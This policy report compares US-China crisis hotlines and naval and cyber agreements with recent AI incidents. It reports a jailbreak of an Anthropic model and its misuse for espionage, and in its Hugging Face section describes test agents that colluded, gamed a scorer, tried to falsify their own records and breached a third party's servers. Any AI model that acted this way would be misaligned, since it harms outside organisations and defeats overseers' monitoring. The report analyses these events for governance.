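China and the United States signed their own maritime agreement in January 1998. Analysts often trace it to an encounter in the Yellow Sea in 1994, when an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine and China sent fighters. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), between the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, expert working groups, and special meetings if both sides agree to hold them. Both sides must also agree on the agenda. The agreement sets no rules for captains or pilots, does not require either side to report an accident, and creates no line to call after one. In June 1998, the two governments opened a direct line between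 their leaders.

Just after 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese naval airfield, where the authorities detained its crew of 24.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the foreign ministry at once, but it was a Sunday and "they weren't answering the phone", he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026). Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, later heard that most senior Chinese leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. He says in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that China apparently had no equivalent of the department's round-the-clock operations centre. Accounts of when the ministry received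 Prueher range from seven to nine that evening. Prueher thinks Chinese officials wanted an agreed position before they spoke to anyone.

The ministry could not immediately get American diplomats access to the crew. It promised access on the second day, but the officer in charge on Hainan refused, and the diplomats first saw the crew late on 3 April. Johnson also says that the process "virtually stopped" when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, and resumed when he came back around 9 April. But the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives 17 April as Jiang's planned return date, and describes an exchange of letters between Secretary of State Colin Powell and a Chinese vice premier while Jiang was away. His absence therefore probably slowed the talks less than Johnson remembers, though top leaders clearly had to make the decisions.

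Prueher says that the two sides wasted two days arguing about whose fault the collision was, until a visiting American scholar persuaded him to drop the subject. On 11 April he signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and sorry that the plane had landed without clearance (Prueher (2001), in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*). Washington insisted that the letter was not an apology, but Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan had language experts confirm that it was, and the crew then flew home.

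Prueher had also prepared for a possible crisis. Early in his posting, he asked Jiang's chief of staff how to send a message without going through the foreign ministry, was given two names, and had tea with both men. He used those contacts in April 2001, when he thought the ministry was relaying his messages poorly. As a former naval pilot, he could also argue about the physics of the collision.

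By contrast, the maritime agreement made no visible difference. The Americans had protested beforehand about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots. The two sides held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, five months after the crew's release. According to a notice from the Office of International Information Programs (2002), the annual meeting of April 2002 was only the third in four years. In 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. Griffiths judges that the agreement had been far less effective than the Soviet one. The two militaries added voluntary rules of behaviour in 2014. Yet consultations under the maritime agreement lapsed between December 2021 and April 2024, as the Institute of Regional Studies notes, and Beijing formally cancelled them for part of that time in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They have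 since resumed, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported a working group in Hawaii in May 2026.

### The cyber agreement of 2015

The 2015 agreement on hacking is the precedent closest to AI in subject, and it came about through US pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing American companies' secrets. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers, and that September, days before Xi's state visit, he threatened countermeasures. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) lists what the two presidents then promised. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets online, and each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity. A new dialogue would meet twice a year and have a hotline. *Obama and Xi Set Up a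 Red Cyberphone* (emptywheel, 2015) quotes the White House's description of the hotline, which was for the "escalation of issues" that arose in answering such requests.

Setting up the line was slow. According to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the officials ran a tabletop exercise in April 2016 and agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures in June, nine months after the summit. They planned to test it before September. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* questioned counting temporary email addresses as a key achievement. There is little public evidence that anyone later used the line in an emergency.

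The promise about theft may have done more than the hotline. According to Reuters' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018), Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was signed. The drop could also reflect fear of sanctions or more careful hackers. Rollins and colleagues also caution that the agreement might not reflect the Chinese military's intentions. The ministries that ran the dialogue handled policing and homeland security, and had no obvious authority over army hackers.

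### The balloon

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line, but Wei declined, according to AP's *It just rang*. Caixin's *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat* (2023) reports that China's defence ministry said the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

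The equipment worked, but Beijing had decided not to talk. It had also refused earlier, after a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American surveillance plane, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Austin did not hold another substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024. One obstacle was that the United States had sanctioned Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018 and would not lift the sanctions to get a meeting.

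CNN (2023) reports Beijing's account that the balloon was a weather craft blown off course, which would mean that China was the side with an accident to report. If the account is true, a warning when the balloon drifted towards Alaska would have taken little effort and might have prevented the whole affair. Instead, China publicly acknowledged the balloon only after the Pentagon had announced it. If the account is false, as American officials believe, no hotline would have helped, because states do not give notice of their spying.

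### Geneva and Lima: the first official talks on AI

Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one, which included officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency.

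The Americans wanted to compare views on the dangers of advanced AI, and they complained about its misuse, including by China. They also wanted a commitment on nuclear weapons. Earlier that month a State Department official had urged China and Russia to match American, British and French statements that only humans would decide on nuclear use. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The United States had said in advance that it would not negotiate over its chip controls. On the day of the meeting it announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

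When national security adviser Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the two sides discussed a second round, but it never took place. This was surely in part because the delegations had come to discuss different things. China gained little from discussing risks with a government that would not discuss chips, and the Americans did not want to spend a meeting on AI safety defending export policy. Time was also short, because from November the Biden administration had only weeks left.

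On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI. Beijing had not said this jointly with Washington before, and only four months earlier it had suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Neither side gave up much, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The statement does not define human control, provides no way to verify it, and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach a president. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military AI in Shenzhen two years later.

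No AI accident had prompted either the Geneva meeting or the Lima statement, which made them easier in one way because nobody had to admit fault. But the Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline eight months after nearly going to war, and their navies negotiated after collisions. In 2024 the officials had only hypothetical accidents to discuss, so postponing a second round seemed harmless.

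### What the scientists agreed

Scientists made more progress, partly because nothing they agreed to was binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Their conveners included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the first statement, participants called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

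In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- help someone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- persistently mislead its designers about its ability to cross the other lines.

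The line on cyberattacks is the most relevant to the events of July 2026. Those events show how hard it is to apply, because agents that break into a company's servers without causing a large loss might not cross it.

A third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with emergencies. In a statement, participants asked states to set up national AI safety authorities and an international body to coordinate them. The authorities and the body would together agree on model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", meaning capability levels at which developers must take extra precautions or stop. This was much more specific than anything governments had discussed in Geneva. Participants at a further meeting in Shanghai in 2025 repeated the call for red lines that outsiders can verify.

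Griffiths attributes much of the success of naval agreements to a professional culture that sailors share across borders. AI researchers have a similar culture, since they read the same papers and have often studied in the same departments. But Yao and Bengio cannot order Alibaba or OpenAI to follow rules the way Admiral Gorshkov could order his captains. If governments decide they want an agreement, the dialogues can supply wording for it and people who already know each other.

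### What gets a line answered

The first requirement is that whoever receives a message has the authority to act on it. The 1963 hotline met this requirement because its messages had to go to the head of government. The 1972 agreement met it at much lower ranks too, because a captain could talk directly to the captain of the ship alongside. In April 2001, however, the Chinese foreign ministry could not even get an American diplomat into a guest house that the navy controlled.

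Where decisions come from the top, officials will probably stay silent until the leadership has decided what to say. A government can shorten that silence by authorising a duty officer in advance to confirm only that the message has arrived, that an investigation has begun and, if known, that no attack is under way.

The Moscow hotline also benefited from regular use in quiet times. Its operators knew it worked because they had used it the day before. Similarly, the admirals who discussed the Black Sea bumping did so at a routine meeting. Hotlines tend to deteriorate when nobody practices using them. South Korea and China set up telephone lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but the Arms Control Association reports that the two countries used them only a handful of times and never in a simulated crisis. Practice is not enough on its own, however, since American and Chinese officers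 had met regularly for years before their consultations broke down in 2022.

Keeping contacts separate from other disputes is the hardest condition to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* shows that military exchanges suffered after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the NATO bombing of a Chinese embassy in 1999, and the EP-3 collision. Washington tends to see a hotline as a safety measure that both sides should maintain most carefully when relations are bad, while Beijing has often treated contact as a reward for the other side's good behavior. Some Chinese officials have compared American proposals for safety rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver.

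The comparison rests on a real argument. The American and Soviet navies both wanted the freedom to sail the world's oceans, so rules for safe encounters suited them equally. Johnson explains that China claims a right to refuse foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which the United States rejects. Rules that made American surveillance flights safer would also make them easier to continue. When China refuses to answer the telephone, it leaves some of the risk of those flights with Washington. North Korea has gone further, leaving the South's calls unanswered for nearly two years from February 2016, after Seoul closed a joint industrial park.

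These conditions may partly result from both governments' fear of an accident, which leads them to appoint someone senior, test the line and keep it separate from their other disputes. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much well-designed procedures achieve without that fear.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Warships and nuclear missiles belong to governments, which usually know where they are. But if an AI agent escapes from a private laboratory, the government of the country where the laboratory is based may first hear about it from the victim.

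A collision at sea also has a known time, place and witnesses, which an intrusion into a computer network often lacks. In 1988 the Soviet navy admitted that it had bumped the American ships on purpose, so the admirals could go straight to discussing what to do about it. After an intrusion by an AI agent, both governments would first have to establish the facts, and the evidence might be in logs that reveal how a company builds and tests its best models.

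The hotline's designers chose text partly to slow leaders down. But AI agents can copy themselves between machines while a translator is still translating the first message, so engineers on both sides may need to exchange technical details, such as which network addresses to block, before any minister has formed a view. The naval agreement is a better model for these exchanges than the hotline.

Civil nuclear power may offer the closest parallel to AI. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington and a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither covered power stations. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border, and both the United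 States and China have joined it. Radiation detectors make this duty easier to enforce, because a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to find out. No comparable detection network exists for AI, so a government whose laboratory had lost control of an AI agent could reasonably hope that nobody abroad would trace it.

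## Claude used for espionage, and the 2026 limits on foreign access

The company that runs an AI model can often see misuse that nobody else can, because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic discovered a hacking operation this way in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

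### What Anthropic reported

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it closed the accounts it found, warned targeted organisations, and shared what it knew with the authorities.

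Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It is unclear what that percentage measures. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people supplied only about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Planning and setup may account for the difference. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

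Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the group, but it published very little evidence, so readers have to take the attribution on trust. The report calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, which would fit several governments. The targets suggest spying more than ordinary crime. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as account records or links to earlier attacks. Security companies often withhold such details so that the culprits can't learn from them.

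Beijing did not accept Anthropic's account. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the report and that China opposes and acts against hacking. He did not rebut any particular claim, though Anthropic had published few that he could have checked.

Several security researchers were unconvinced too. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check their own systems. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, changing the number of requests Claude made from thousands per second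 to thousands in total, often several per second.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta had its own interest in open models. These doubts mostly concern how autonomous Claude was and who was using it. They give little reason to think Anthropic invented the operation, since it had notified organisations that were attacked, and they could have contradicted its account.

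Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and early that September it had also barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were in China. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, those rules had failed to keep out the users they were meant to block.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests) to restrict its hacking abilities. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both.

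The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It mainly required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located (Bloomberg, 2026). In American export law, that term excludes citizens, permanent residents and some refugees, so reports that the order limited the models to US citizens are slightly wrong. The order did apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

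Accounts differ on who lost access and for how long, partly because the legal restriction and its practical effect were different.

| Dates | Who needed a licence | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Nobody | Selected partners | The public |
| 12–26 June | All foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Foreign persons outside an approved list | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
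| From 30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public, from 1 July |

The controls lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, while S&P Global (2026) gives roughly two and a half. S&P Global also calls the outcome a partial reversal, which fits Lutnick's letter of 26 June but not his complete withdrawal of the controls on 30 June. The order barred foreign nationals, but Americans lost the models as well. The approved list in the 26 June letter covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longest. They no longer needed a licence on 30 June, but Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

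### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if its goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can do this by private letter, without a public rule.

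It is doubtful that either power covers what Anthropic was doing. The company sends answers to its customers but keeps the model on servers it controls. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already could. Lawfare still found the legal theory plausible on its face, because export law covers intangible technology and its release to foreigners inside the United States. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. When the department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips that November, it put the licence requirement on whoever supplies the chips, which largely avoids the question of whether remote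 use is an export.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Members of both parties criticised how the bureau worked. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

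### How much the order was about China

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, meaning a way to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud suppliers, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 12 June, according to PBS. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials said they had shown the findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

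The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw the model and left the government little choice. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei asked for more time and information, which an official who thought the danger urgent could well have taken as a refusal.

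They also disagree about the launch. Reuters quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. 9to5Mac relays an Axios report that the administration had tried to stop the release. Both claims come from anonymous sources, and both could be true if the officials who tested the model and those who opposed the launch worked in different offices.

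Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This is weaker evidence of his motives than it seems, because the regulation he invoked applies only to such services, so he would have had to mention them whatever his reasons. But according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also says that suspicion of Chinese access was part of the reason for the limits. No one has published the organisation's name or shown that it misused the model.

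Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have influenced the order. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Most likely, the jailbreak triggered the order, existing suspicion about China made it seem more urgent, and bad relations with Anthropic made a negotiated fix less likely.

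### How it ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests, which then go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

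On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the bureau had evaluated the risks "now presented" and withdrawn the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes had persuaded the department. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The company thus recovered its product by working more closely with the government that had shut it down, which Lutnick said would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

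### Responses that nobody tried

In the espionage case, Washington could have sought a joint inquiry by asking Beijing for help under their 2015 cyber agreement, but no public sign suggests that it did. Asking a government to investigate its own spies is unlikely to produce the truth, and American officials would not have wanted to hand over Anthropic's records. But a request would have taken little effort, and Beijing would have had to give a specific answer or visibly decline. It would also have been useful if Anthropic had identified the wrong culprit.

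A shared technical warning would have been easier, because it does not require agreement on who was responsible. Anthropic gave information to affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. It could also have published traces of the attack for network defenders everywhere, including in China, but that would have shown the hackers how it had caught them. Anthropic thought other frontier models, which would include Chinese ones, were probably open to the same misuse.

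After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Two governments could use such a scale to warn each other about a problem without showing each other their models. Anthropic said it hoped its arrangements would become a template for global coordination, but it named no Chinese company among its partners.

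Developers could also release such models more slowly. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier version because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. If Anthropic had started a 30-day review on the day he signed, the review would have finished on 2 July, one day after Fable 5 actually returned. It might still have missed the jailbreak, since American and British government testers and others had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. But if the fault had been found before launch, it would have affected no customers. OpenAI did something similar on 26 June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at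 the government's request.

### Was cutting off access the right safety measure?

The case for the order rests on the uncertainty that Friday afternoon. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If Amazon had found a way through those safeguards, others might too, and the GTG-1002 report had described what a capable group could do with a much weaker model. A government can restore access to a model in a few weeks, but it can't undo the theft of data from a hospital or a ministry. Officials had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal but didn't get one. The order also led to a stronger classifier within 18 days and showed that Washington would stop a leading American developer even while worrying about China.

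Anthropic's later tests weaken this case. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The models tested included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If the results are right, the order only denied foreigners capabilities that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's opposing view, that the jailbreak had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger version. But more than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department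 that assesses such risks.

Whatever the jailbreak could do, nationality was a poor way to decide who should have the model. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak too, and foreign users such as a Canadian hospital's security team posed no threat. Spies can lie about where they are from, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese users had apparently not stopped GTG-1002. Temporarily withdrawing the model from everyone, and openly citing the flaw as the reason, would have dealt with the risk more directly. Anthropic did end up temporarily withdrawing it from everyone, but only because it could not tell users apart by nationality.

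The order damaged trust among allies. Friendly countries lost a defensive tool overnight, and American organisations were the first to get it back. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the administration had a programme to sell complete American AI systems to those same allies. Foreign buyers now had to consider that Washington could switch off such a system with a private letter.

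The effect on Beijing is harder to judge. Chinese users had no lawful access to lose, and the two governments still agreed on an AI dialogue three months later, so the order can't have ruined relations completely. But it probably confirmed many Chinese officials' view that Washington treats American AI as a strategic asset and calls its restrictions safety measures. The GTG-1002 report had given them similar grounds for suspicion, because an American company accused China without publishing its evidence. Officials who hold this view will look for a hidden motive in the next American warning, even if it is sincere.

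Both cases also affect what companies will want to disclose. Anthropic chose to report an embarrassing misuse of its product publicly, and critics called the disclosure a marketing exercise. Amazon reported a flaw, and within hours the government's response had cut off users worldwide from a commercial product. Anthropic has since offered outside researchers a formal way to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has a reason to fix it quietly, and a Chinese developer has even less reason to tell anyone in the United States.

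## The Hugging Face breach and the companies' pauses

Less than two weeks after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI had no chance to fix the problem quietly. Between then and the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for Chinese developers to do the same.

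### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a short string of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The main model in the attack was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

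OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and had largely died down two days later. The agents obtained some private data and access keys, and used accounts at four other online services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

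Some agents took no part in the attack, writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. Another noted that it should not harm real systems but went ahead after a different agent sent it a "GO" message. OpenAI concluded that it had to train its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

### How it came to light

The first warning signs appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, along with cases of forbidden internet access. But the managers who handled a related system failure in early July did not understand what the agents were doing, and they restarted the tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

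Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out serious alerts from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, but the company did not yet know which model had powered them. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the access keys its agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring was running on these tests.

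For five days, the public knew about an AI attack, but nobody had said where it came from. The two companies were on good terms and quickly began working together. Those five days would have been far more dangerous if the victim had been a Chinese ministry.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It wanted to use AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial frontier models it tried blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. To investigate an accident involving American models, the company therefore relied on a Chinese one, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety filters, and OpenAI later gave it special access to OpenAI models for security work.

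### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first thought that the agents had wanted the test's solutions, which they expected to find on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within about four hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the proof and to reject cheating, so they looked for ways to make cheating pass as honest work. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

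The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. They could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores. In its August account, OpenAI accepts much of this but still calls the search for solutions online a primary cause. It adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

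The investigators found no broad plan against people. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they did try to falsify records of their own actions. Their motives are reassuring, but the agents were still dangerous because they launched a large attack on a third party's servers just to pass a test.

The inquiry had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, which were so long that they had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove private information from their report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its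 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that this period was narrow. The inquiry did not cover the earlier episodes in training or the quality of OpenAI's repairs. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

OpenAI blames training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no solution, missing monitors and poor handling of early warnings. It does not list pressure from competitors, which may still have mattered, though no public evidence settles the question. A company in less of a hurry might have waited to restart the tests until it knew why its systems had failed in early July.

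### The other cases of 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar incidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in a security test gave it internet access. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. The Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Transluce, a research group, found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not firmly blame the company.

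By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). All the companies in these cases are American, which may partly reflect who investigates and discloses incidents. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

### What the companies stopped

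On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down. It cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety rules. Most of the pauses concern reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's main training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The table also includes limits on releasing models or using them inside the company.

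| Start | Company | What stopped | What continued | Length and condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 July | OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Other research, and soon a more restricted way to run code | Varied by project; each had to meet new security controls |
| July or August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks, to strengthen research systems and extend monitoring |
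| July or August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until 28 August; needed more evidence of safe behaviour |
| August | OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of the strictest security rules | Astra work that met them | Varied by project; each had to move to a more secure system |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests | Other training | Several weeks |
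| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Services for customers, and AI agents testing the new defences | 11 days; needed confidence in additional safeguards |
| 28 September (announced) | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to earlier models | Open-ended; the model had to meet OpenAI's safety standard |
| November | Anthropic | Main training of its next model | Smaller internal research | At least six weeks, into January; longer if safety progress is too slow |
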